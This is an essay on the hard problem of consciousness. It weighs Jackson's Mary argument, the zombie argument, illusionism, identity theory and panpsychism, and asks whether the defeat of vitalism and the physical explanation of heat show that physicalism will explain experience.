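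Jackson distinguished his argument from Nagel's discussion of what it is like to be a bat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, Nagel argued only that we don't yet understand how physicalism could be true, not that it is false. Jackson thought that our inability to imagine a bat's experience was no objection to physicalism, which does not imply that we can imagine it. But he argued that if physicalism were true, Mary would already have all the information about seeing red and would not need to imagine anything.

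Some physicalists reply that Mary gains an ability rather than a fact. She can now recognise and picture red, much as someone who learns to swim gains something that reading about swimming cannot provide. She probably does gain an ability, but she might also wonder whether red looks the same to other people, and the answer would be a fact. Other physicalists say that she learns an old fact in a new way, like someone who knows that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* and then hears that Samuel Clemens did.

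Jackson himself changed his mind in the late 1990s, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* notes. In *Mind and Illusion*, he says the scientific case for physicalism is so strong that the knowledge argument must go wrong somewhere. He thinks it confuses what an experience represents with a property the experience has. When someone sees a tomato, the experience represents something as red, but this doesn't require anything in the mind to be red, just as a belief in unicorns doesn't require a unicorn. On his view, then, experience has no special redness for Mary to discover. *Jackson's apostasy* (2002) calls an earlier version of his case "subtly question-begging".

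Chalmers objects to explanations of this kind because "represent" has two meanings. It can mean just responding appropriately to something, such as movement. Neuroscientists can explain how the brain does that, but people with blindsight seem to respond to movement without consciously seeing it. "Represent" can also mean having an experience as if something were moving, and representation in that sense is as hard to explain as experience.

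### The zombie argument

In philosophy, a zombie is a creature physically identical to a conscious person but with no experience. A woman's zombie twin would say how good her coffee smelled, although she would experience no smell. Philosophers who use the idea generally don't think that zombies exist, or that they could exist under our laws of nature. Their argument requires only that zombies be possible in a broader sense, so that God, for example, could have made a world of them.

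1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are possible.
3. If zombies are possible, consciousness is not physical.
4. So consciousness is not physical.

Premise 3 follows from the definition of physicalism, which rules out a world with all our physical facts and none of our experiences.

Premise 1 means that careful reflection reveals no contradiction in the idea of a zombie. The idea of a world physically identical to ours but without life is contradictory, because the animals in it would still grow, breathe and reproduce. Physicalists can reply that people often fail to notice contradictions in what they imagine. Someone who has never seen Euclid's proof, for example, may think there could be a largest prime number. Zombies may likewise seem coherent only because we know so little about brains. But if Chalmers is right that physical accounts give only structure and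 function, knowing more about brains would not reveal a contradiction.

One objection to premise 2 is that not everything that seems conceivable is possible. Saul Kripke argued that water must be H₂O, because being H₂O is what makes something water, even though it seems conceivable that it isn't. He explained such cases by saying that we misdescribe what we imagine. A different liquid could have filled the rivers and tasted like water, and when we imagine this, we wrongly call that liquid water. He thought this explanation would not work for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain.

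We might instead be wrong to think of the zombie world as a complete physical copy of ours. It might match our world in everything particles do but not in what they are in themselves. Chalmers accepts this possibility, so he concludes only that either physicalism is false or consciousness depends on the inner nature of matter.

Carroll replies that it is also conceivable that consciousness is nothing more than physical processes. If everything conceivable is possible, this is possible too. But if the right physical processes amount to consciousness, a creature with those processes can't lack it, so zombies are impossible. Anyone convinced by one of these arguments has already rejected the first premise of the other. The zombie argument is therefore a clear way to state the disagreement, but it gives a physicalist little new reason to change their mind.

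In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which David Bourget and Chalmers ran, about 37% of philosophers thought zombies were conceivable but not possible, and 16% thought they were inconceivable. These are the two main physicalist replies. Another 24% thought zombies were possible.

### The reply that there are only functions

Physicalists can deny that zombies are conceivable by denying that experience is anything more than what the brain does. Dennett argues for this in *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness* by listing what impresses him about his own mind, including delight, feelings of foreboding, memories that move him to tears and his inability to keep more than a few things in mind at once. He thinks these are all things his mind does or tends to do. If we take them away, he says, nothing remains except some people's conviction that there is a further quality, one that cannot please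 or annoy us or remind us of anything.

The example of the woman's coffee shows how strong this argument can be. If she lost her ability to tell coffee from tea, her pleasure in it, the memory of the kitchen, the urge to reach for the cup and her readiness to describe the smell, it is hard to say what would be left of her experience of the smell.

Dennett also thinks that scientists create the hard problem by putting experience aside until later. They once made a similar mistake about vision, treating it as though the eyes sent a picture to a screen in the brain and analysis began only there. Analysis begins in the retina, and there is no separate step at which someone inside looks at the picture.

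Illusionists also reject the further quality. The Montreal Review's *Brian McLaughlin On the Problem of Consciousness* describes Keith Frankish's view that we systematically misrepresent our experiences as having special qualities. The best argument for this view is about why we believe in those qualities. When someone says that no physical account could capture the smell of coffee, their mouth moves, and if physics is causally closed, that movement has a physical explanation. Neuroscientists could in principle explain why people talk about a hard problem without mentioning any special qualities. We usually give up a belief if we can fully explain why we hold it without supposing that it is true. For example, someone who believed in a ghost because of noises at night has no reason to keep believing in it after learning that draughts and loose floorboards caused them.

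Chalmers considers this perhaps the most interesting argument on the other side. He replies that explaining what people say about experience may remove an observer's reason to believe in it, but not their own reason. The woman doesn't infer that the coffee smells of something from her saying so. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers adds that nobody proposed experience as a theory to explain behaviour, so it doesn't matter that behaviour can be explained without it. He also criticises Dennett's subtraction with an analogy from Gregg Rosenberg. Without hue, there may be nothing left worth calling a colour, but colours also have brightness and saturation. Likewise, experience might be impossible without its functions and still be more than those functions.

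Dennett's view seems to deny something obvious. Illusions are normally experiences themselves, since someone who sees a mirage does see something. An illusionist has to say that a person with a broken leg reacts to the injury, is distressed by it and judges that it hurts, but that there is no further fact about how it feels. This position is consistent with every experiment. Dennett and Chalmers disagree about what there is to explain, so more data about what brains do will probably not settle the matter.

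### The reply that experience is a brain process

Physicalists can instead accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. On this view, experience is real and identical to some brain process, although our concepts of the two are very different. Hardcastle, in *The Why of Consciousness*, calls this process C. She compares a sceptic who asks why C should be conscious to a "water-mysterian", who accepts all of chemistry but wants to know why water is H₂O. She thinks nothing would satisfy such a person, because the problem lies in their concepts. Hardcastle denies that the identity of consciousness with C is a brute fact, since brute facts ought to concern the most basic things in nature, not animal biology. She expects the identity to seem natural once it fits into a fuller theory of the brain.

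David Papineau argues that identities don't need explaining. We may wonder why two people always turn up in the same places, but once we learn that they are one person using two names, there is nothing left to explain. Identity theorists also have a simple account of how experience affects behaviour. On their view, a woman's experience of smelling coffee can help to move her arm because that experience is activity in her brain.

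Chalmers answers that we can deduce other scientific identities from the physical facts. "Gene" means roughly whatever carries hereditary characteristics, so anyone who knew everything about DNA could deduce that genes are made of it. Mary could deduce this in her black-and-white room, but not that brain state C is the experience of seeing red. The identity theorist therefore has to link C to experience with a principle that does not follow from anything more basic. Chalmers says that such principles are fundamental laws elsewhere in science, and that calling this one an identity doesn't explain it.

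Jackson partly agrees, although he is a physicalist. He points out that the motion of molecules explains everything a gas does. If we could not deduce from this that the gas has a temperature, we would have no reason to believe it has one. He therefore thinks physicalists must show how someone could in principle deduce from physical facts what colour experience is like.

Other identity theorists try to explain why the deduction is impossible. Brian Loar suggested that we think about our experiences with an unusual kind of concept. We might think of water as the liquid in rivers and lakes, and chemists can then find out what fits that description. But we think of a pain as *that* feeling, by having it or remembering it. If the concept contains no description, nothing connects it with a neuroscientist's account of C, even if both refer to the same thing. The explanatory gap would then come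 from the way we think, and would exist even if physicalism were true.

This is probably the best physicalist reply. It lets physicalists accept that Mary learns something and that we can conceive of zombies, without adding anything non-physical to the world. Chalmers objects to a related proposal by Christopher Hill because psychologists might be able to explain any of our intuitions about what is possible, including true ones, such as the intuition that there could be red squares. He has also asked whether zombies would have these special concepts. If they would, the concepts can't explain why we know what pain is like and zombies don't. If they wouldn't, we need to explain why our brains give us the concepts, which leaves a similar gap. Physicalists can answer that they never promised to close the gap, only to show that we should expect one even if experience is physical. That is a reasonable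 defence of physicalism, but it doesn't explain why C feels as it does.

### Adding experience without changing physics

Opponents of physicalism can also leave physics as it is. Epiphenomenalists, who think experience has no physical effects, can add fundamental laws stating which brain states produce which experiences. In his 1982 paper, Jackson defended this view against the objection that pain obviously makes us pull our hands away. He argued that one brain event might produce both the pain and the movement, just as a film projector produces both the image of Lee Marvin's fist and the image of John Wayne's head jerking back, although the first seems to cause the second. Chalmers similarly argues that natural selection could favour certain brains for what they do, and the extra laws would ensure that those brains had experiences too.

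If experience has no effects, it seems very lucky that our experiences suit our behaviour so well. The extra laws could have made burns feel delightful, and people would still have pulled their hands away and complained of pain.

Russellian monism, the family of views that includes Goff's panpsychism, allows experience to have physical effects. It is named after Bertrand Russell, who pointed out in the 1920s that physicists describe matter only by its relations and effects. Experience may be the one thing whose inner nature we know directly, so perhaps the inner nature of matter is experience, as Goff believes, or some simpler property that can combine to form experience. Either way, this inner nature would help produce the behaviour that physicists describe.

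This view has its own difficulty, the combination problem. Nobody knows how the inner natures of all the particles in a brain could combine into one woman's experience of smelling coffee. Chalmers calls this "easily the most serious problem" for the view. He thinks it may only reflect our ignorance, whereas he sees a positive reason to think that structure and function cannot add up to experience. But we have no example of small experiences combining into a larger one, and it is as hard to see how they could as it is to see how neurons could produce the experience of a smell.

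### The zombie who writes the same papers

In *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)*, Carroll objects to any view that adds experience without changing what matter does. In a zombie world, he says, his zombie counterpart writes exactly the same paper, and a zombie Goff writes *Galileo's Error*. The zombies sincerely report that they have looked into their own minds and found more there than physics can describe, and they are wrong. Yet their words have the same physical causes as ours. Carroll concludes that if zombies are conceivable, introspection gives us no evidence that consciousness is non-physical.

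Chalmers replies that the evidence is the experience itself, not what someone says about it. He thinks an experience can be part of a belief. When the woman believes that her coffee smells like *this*, her experience of the smell is part of her belief, so her zombie twin has a different belief despite saying the same words. An observer could not tell which of them was conscious, but the woman has her own experience as evidence.

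This may explain how she could know about her own experience, but not why her statements about it are true. According to epiphenomenalists, her experience of the smell doesn't affect what she says, and no experience affects the brain activity that leads philosophers to defend epiphenomenalism. The view is consistent, but its supporters have to accept that they would have made the same arguments if they had never experienced anything.

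Russellian monists have a better answer, because they think experience produces behaviour in our world, even if something else could have produced it in another world. Goff compares this to software that can run on different kinds of hardware. Carroll responds that a coffee cup will rest equally well on an iron table or a wooden one, so the iron doesn't explain why the cup doesn't fall. He is right that a panpsychist's explanation of behaviour is no better than a physicist's. But a panpsychist wants to know what the table is made of, and explaining why the cup stays up doesn't answer that. Carroll's objection is still a problem for Russellian monists, because people would say the same things whatever the inner nature of matter was, so their reports can't show that this inner nature is experience.

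Identity theorists avoid this problem because they think experience is one of the physical causes of what people say about it. This makes physicalism more attractive than either alternative, but it doesn't close the explanatory gap. Carroll himself says he has no good ideas about how consciousness works.

### What this means for the "no gap" argument

Most of these views agree that nothing outside physics moves a neuron. They disagree about whether a complete physical account would leave anything out.

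| View | Does anything non-physical affect neurons? | What would a complete physical account leave out? |
|---|---|---|
| Only functions exist (Dennett, illusionism) | No | Nothing |
| Identity theory with special concepts | No | No facts, but we could not see why the brain process feels as it does |
| Epiphenomenalism | No | Experience, and the laws linking it to the brain |
| Russellian monism | No | The inner nature of matter |
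| Interactionist dualism | Yes | Experience, and some of the causes of behaviour |

The first four views lead to the same predictions about when each neuron fires. Evidence that neurons obey known physics therefore counts against interactionist dualism but doesn't show which of the others is right. A person can consistently believe that no new force acts in the brain and that the physical account of experience is incomplete.

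Even some physicalists seem to think experience poses a special problem. In the 2020 survey, 62% of philosophers accepted that there is a hard problem and 52% favoured physicalism. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some philosophers must have accepted both, unless very different people answered the two questions. On the question about consciousness, about 33% favoured functionalism, 22% dualism, 13% identity theory, 8% panpsychism and 5% eliminativism, the view that consciousness in the disputed sense does not exist.

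There is a strong argument that everything the brain does, including remembering, deciding and talking about experience, can be explained without new science. To extend that argument to experience itself, a physicalist has to add one of two claims. One is that nothing is left to explain once the brain's functions have been explained. The other is that experience is identical to brain activity, and that we can accept this without being able to see why it is true. Both are defensible, but they are philosophical claims, not findings of neuroscience.

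Chalmers's view would not necessarily require very different research from identity theory. He wants laws that link brain activity to experience, and researchers would look for them by comparing brain activity with what people report. They already made such comparisons to set the threshold for the perturbational complexity index. An identity theorist would use the same comparisons to find out which brain process is identical to a given experience. Chalmers says that identity theory is as non-reductive in explanation as his own view, since both need a linking principle that nobody can derive from physics. The two sides could agree on every link between brain states and experiences and still disagree about whether those links were laws or identities.

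## Whether the history of vitalism and heat is a guide to consciousness

Many physicalists expect the explanatory gap to close because people have underestimated physical explanation before. McGill University's *When the History of Science Sheds Light on the Philosophy of Mind* recalls that vitalists thought living things had a special inner force, and that biologists went on to explain life by the interactions of molecules. It compares this with current attempts to explain consciousness, but adds that nobody can be certain they will succeed. The argument from precedent runs as follows:

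1. Life, heat and light once seemed impossible to explain physically.
2. Scientists later explained all three physically.
3. Consciousness now seems impossible to explain physically.
4. So scientists will probably explain it physically too.

In a lecture quoted in *Might Overcoming the Explanatory Gap Be Like Overcoming Vitalism?* (LaPorte, 2008), the philosopher John Searle said, "We've been in this situation before in the history of science." He thinks the mystery of life disappeared as biologists learned more about the chemistry of living things, and that the mystery of consciousness will disappear in the same way as neuroscientists learn more about the brain.

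### Dennett's imaginary vitalist

Vitalists believe that living things contain something non-physical or obey different principles from lifeless ones, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vitalism* (1998). Dennett imagines a vitalist who accepts that molecular biologists will eventually explain reproduction, growth, metabolism, self-repair and defence against disease, but calls these the easy problems of life. The vitalist says the hard problem is life itself, because we can imagine something that does all these things without being alive.

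Dennett replies that the vitalist cannot really imagine this, since being alive is nothing more than doing such things. He thinks people who ask why experience accompanies the brain's functions make the same mistake. Chalmers agrees that the vitalist is confused, so Dennett challenges him to show that his own question is better than the vitalist's.

Dennett also makes fun of Chalmers's proposal to treat experience as a basic feature of the world, like mass and charge. He invents "cutism", the theory that cuteness is also a basic feature because some things are obviously cute and it is hard to say why.

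### The Churchlands on heat and light

*Can Neurobiology Teach us Anything about Consciousness?* (Patricia Churchland, 1995) discusses an error in a Betty Crocker microwave cookbook. The book correctly explains that microwaves make the water molecules in food move faster, but it adds that friction from their collisions then causes heat. In fact, the faster motion already is the rise in temperature. Physicists identify the two because this explains burning, conduction and the warmth of the sun much more simply than treating heat as a separate thing that motion produces. Churchland thinks that people who say the brain causes consciousness but is not identical to it may be making the same error.

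In *The Hornswoggle Problem* (1996), Churchland recalls a biology teacher who could not imagine how living things could come from dead molecules and concluded that chemistry would never explain them. She calls this an argument from ignorance, since what someone can imagine depends on what they know. She also cites Crick's reply to the zombie argument, that someone might equally claim to imagine a gas that is not hot even though its molecules move fast.

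Her husband, Paul Churchland, imagined a nineteenth-century philosopher who insists that electromagnetism can never explain "luminescence", the brightness of light itself. In a later paper, Churchland (2011) lists other identities that everyone now accepts, including that water is H₂O and that stars are thermonuclear furnaces.

These examples show only that a true theory can seem absurd at first. Patricia Churchland says they are not positive evidence that neuroscience will explain the mind.

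### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers answers that we should list what needs explaining about something before asking whether science has explained it. For life, the list includes reproduction, adaptation and metabolism, which are all functions. He says real vitalists doubted whether matter could perform such complicated functions, and did not ask why life accompanied them. He thinks it is no accident that Dennett had to imagine a vitalist who asked this.

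Heat expands metals, starts fires, spreads from one object to another and feels hot. The motion of molecules explains all of these except the feeling. Physicists could reasonably leave the feeling for a future theory of consciousness, but anyone trying to explain consciousness has to account for it.

Chalmers thinks the same is true of light. Paul Churchland imagines a philosopher who argues that physics leaves out light's visibility, that a blind scientist could know all of physics without knowing luminescence, and that a world might have all our electromagnetic waves and still be dark. Chalmers replies that each of these arguments is about the experience of seeing, and that we have no reason to believe in luminescence if it is supposed to be something else. He treats cuteness similarly. Once we have explained how cute people look and behave, and our experience of them as cute, he thinks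 nothing is left to explain.

He argues that these cases differ from consciousness in how we learn about them. We learn about living things, hot objects and lamps by observing what they are made of and what they do, so we could have no evidence of a further property that did nothing. But we know our own experiences directly. An illusionist would deny that this knowledge is reliable, but the argument still explains why someone could reject a hard problem of life and accept one about consciousness.

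Dennett's paper partly supports Chalmers's history of vitalism. Dennett writes that nobody would have taken vitalism seriously "for a minute" if vitalists had not had reproduction, metabolism and self-repair to explain, and that vitalism failed once biologists explained these in other ways. He is criticising Chalmers for having no such independent evidence for treating experience as basic. But his point also implies that vitalists were mainly concerned with functions.

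### What real vitalists argued

LaPorte finds that "vitalism" covered at least seven different claims, and that research on mechanisms refuted only some of them.

One vitalist claim was that only living tissue can make organic chemicals. In 1828 the German chemist Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a substance in urine, by heating ammonia with cyanate. The Swedish chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius concluded that urea was not fully organic. Wöhler's result was also open to doubt because he had obtained his cyanate from an animal's horn. In 1845 Hermann Kolbe made acetic acid from purely inorganic materials. Vitalists then retreated to narrower claims, such as Louis Pasteur's view that fermentation requires living organisms, which also turned out to be wrong.

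Vitalists also claimed that physical processes cannot control how an embryo develops. Wilhelm Roux had killed one cell of a two-cell frog embryo, and the other grew into half an embryo, as one might expect if each cell contained the machinery for only part of the body. In 1891 Hans Driesch separated the two cells of a sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a small but complete animal. He argued that no machine could do this, because cutting a machine in two destroys it. He inferred that a non-physical "entelechy" directs development by holding back some chemical reactions and allowing others.

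Brian Garrett discusses Driesch in a chapter of *Vitalism and the Scientific Image in Post-Enlightenment Life Science, 1800–2010* (Normandin and Wolfe, 2013). The geneticist H. S. Jennings and others replied that the discovery of chromosomes had made Driesch's argument obsolete, because each of the separated cells did contain its own tiny machinery. By 1930 the biochemist Joseph Needham could say that the entelechy had "no future" in theoretical biology. LaPorte notes that few biologists had ever followed Driesch. Biologists rejected the entelechy while they were still far from a full account of development.

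These disputes fit Chalmers's description, since both sides wanted to know which causes were at work in living things. LaPorte contrasts digestion with pain to show how such questions differ from the explanatory gap. Digestion, like the circulation of the blood, follows from the physical facts, so if a stomach digested nothing under all the right conditions, our account of the chemistry would be wrong. If an injured soldier's C-fibres fired and he tasted beer instead of feeling pain, neuroscientists would have to revise the link between C-fibres and pain, but they might not have to change their account of how nerve cells affect one another.

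Garrett (2006), in *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness*, disagrees with Chalmers and argues that Dennett's analogy has merit and that scepticism is called for. Some early vitalists do sound rather like the one Dennett made up. In 1701 the English botanist Nehemiah Grew argued that the parts of a watch are no more alive assembled than in a heap. He thought that joining nerves to an ear, a brain to the nerves and spirits to the brain only adds one body to another and can never produce life. *Vitalistické přístupy k životu v raně novověké Anglii* finds that early modern English vitalists disagreed about whether life belonged to spirit or to matter, but agreed that it was irreducible and that it extended to things we call inorganic. If even stones are alive, as this view implies, then life cannot consist of growing and reproducing.

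Chalmers's claim that real vitalists asked only about functions is therefore too sweeping. But these examples are not quite the precedent Dennett needs. Grew's example was an ear, and hearing was one of the things he thought matter could not do by itself. Margaret Cavendish, another English writer of the period, believed that all matter perceives. Both connected life closely with mind, so at least part of what they thought mechanism left out was experience.

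The connection between life and mind lasted into the twentieth century. LaPorte points out that consciousness was one of the main arguments for vitalism in L. R. Wheeler's 1939 book on the subject, and that no discovery about mechanisms has answered that argument. Searle therefore cannot use the defeat of vitalism as an independent precedent for consciousness, because the vitalists had already raised the same problem and biologists left it unsolved when they stopped discussing vitalism.

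Grew's mistake still gives Dennett some support. Grew was sure that life required more than the right arrangement of parts, and biologists now think he misunderstood what life is. People today might be equally mistaken about experience. This is only a modest reason to be less confident in the zombie argument, because being wrong about life does not make someone wrong about everything they find hard to explain.

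In a 2013 chapter, Garrett predicts that today's non-reductive theories of mind will be abandoned, as vitalism was. He argues that they have little scientific support and cannot explain how anything irreducible could affect matter. Interactionist dualism could fail for the same reasons as Driesch's theory. But epiphenomenalism and Russellian monism posit no extra forces, so no discovery like that of chromosomes could refute them.

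### Slippery, shiny water

Searle also compares consciousness to the slipperiness and shininess of water. Water is made only of H₂O molecules, none of which is slippery or shiny on its own. In the same way, a brain might be conscious even though no single neuron is.

Tallis argues in *Against Neural Philosophy Of Mind* that we get from molecules to slippery, shiny water by changing the scale at which we pay attention. Paying attention at any scale requires consciousness, so he thinks this change cannot explain how consciousness arises from neurons.

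Tallis has a point about how water looks and feels, but not about everything water does. A wet road makes a car skid whether or not anyone notices, and physicists can explain the skid by how the molecules move past one another. They can also explain why a smooth surface reflects light. Only what it is like to feel slipperiness or see shininess requires an observer. The comparison with water therefore has the same limitation as those with heat and light.

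### How much the precedent supports

The strength of the argument depends on which cases we count. Laplace's rule of succession offers a rough illustration. If s out of n similar attempts have succeeded and we know nothing else, the chance that the next one will succeed is:

P = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

With life, heat and light as three successes out of three, P is 80%. With ten separate biological successes, such as digestion and fermentation, it is 92%. But people who make the argument usually choose famous successes, and the history of physics also includes cases that ended differently.

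Gravity is one case where the expected reduction failed. Many natural philosophers of the seventeenth century shared Descartes's belief that matter acts only by contact. Newton's law described how the sun attracts the planets, but nobody found a way to reduce this attraction to particles pushing one another. In *The Mysteries of Nature* (2009), Noam Chomsky recalls David Hume's judgement that Isaac Newton had revealed the "imperfections of the mechanical philosophy". Physicists instead changed their idea of what a physical explanation could be. If we count gravity as a failure alongside the three successes, P falls to 67%.

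Even light is not a simple case of reduction. Nineteenth-century physicists identified it with electromagnetic waves, then tried to explain those waves as vibrations in a mechanical medium. They failed, and their successors accepted electromagnetic fields as basic.

| Case | What physicists or biologists explained | How they explained it | What they left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Growth, metabolism and reproduction | Chemistry, including genetics | Consciousness, which some vitalists had included |
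| Heat | Expansion, burning and conduction | The motion of molecules | The feeling of warmth |
| Light | Reflection, bending and speed | Electromagnetic fields, which they accepted as basic | What seeing is like |
| Gravity | Falling objects and orbits | New laws in place of contact | Why matter attracts at all, in Newton's theory |

Chalmers can point to cases where physicists accepted something new as basic. Dennett answers that physicists had independent evidence for each addition, and gravity and electromagnetic fields did explain how things move. Chalmers replies that experience is its own evidence, just as the evidence for space and time is itself about space and time. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows whether consciousness will turn out to be basic, like gravity, or explained by something more basic, like heat.

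Laplace's rule also assumes that the cases are alike in the ways that matter. In every success so far, scientists explained what something does. Patricia Churchland suggests that the division between easy and hard problems may be like the medieval division between physics below and above the moon, which later physicists abandoned. But planets and falling stones both move, so one theory of motion could cover them. To use that case as a precedent for experience, she would first have to show that experience is also something the brain does, which Chalmers denies.

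The precedent is therefore strong evidence about forces and mechanisms. Vitalists repeatedly said that some activity of living things needed a special cause, and biologists repeatedly found an ordinary one. Remembering a kitchen, deciding to have coffee and saying that it smells good are also activities, so we should expect physical explanations of them. The precedent is much weaker evidence about why the coffee smells like anything. Scientists have not yet explained an experience in the way they explained heat, and they explained heat and light partly by leaving out how they feel and look. That isn't evidence that scientists will fail to explain experience, because they were not trying to explain it in those cases.

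Physiologists replaced Descartes's hydraulic theory of nerves with another physical mechanism, so the case is evidence about mechanisms. But Descartes attributed the pain of a burn to the soul, so the history of his theory is very little help in judging whether a better account of nerves would explain that pain.
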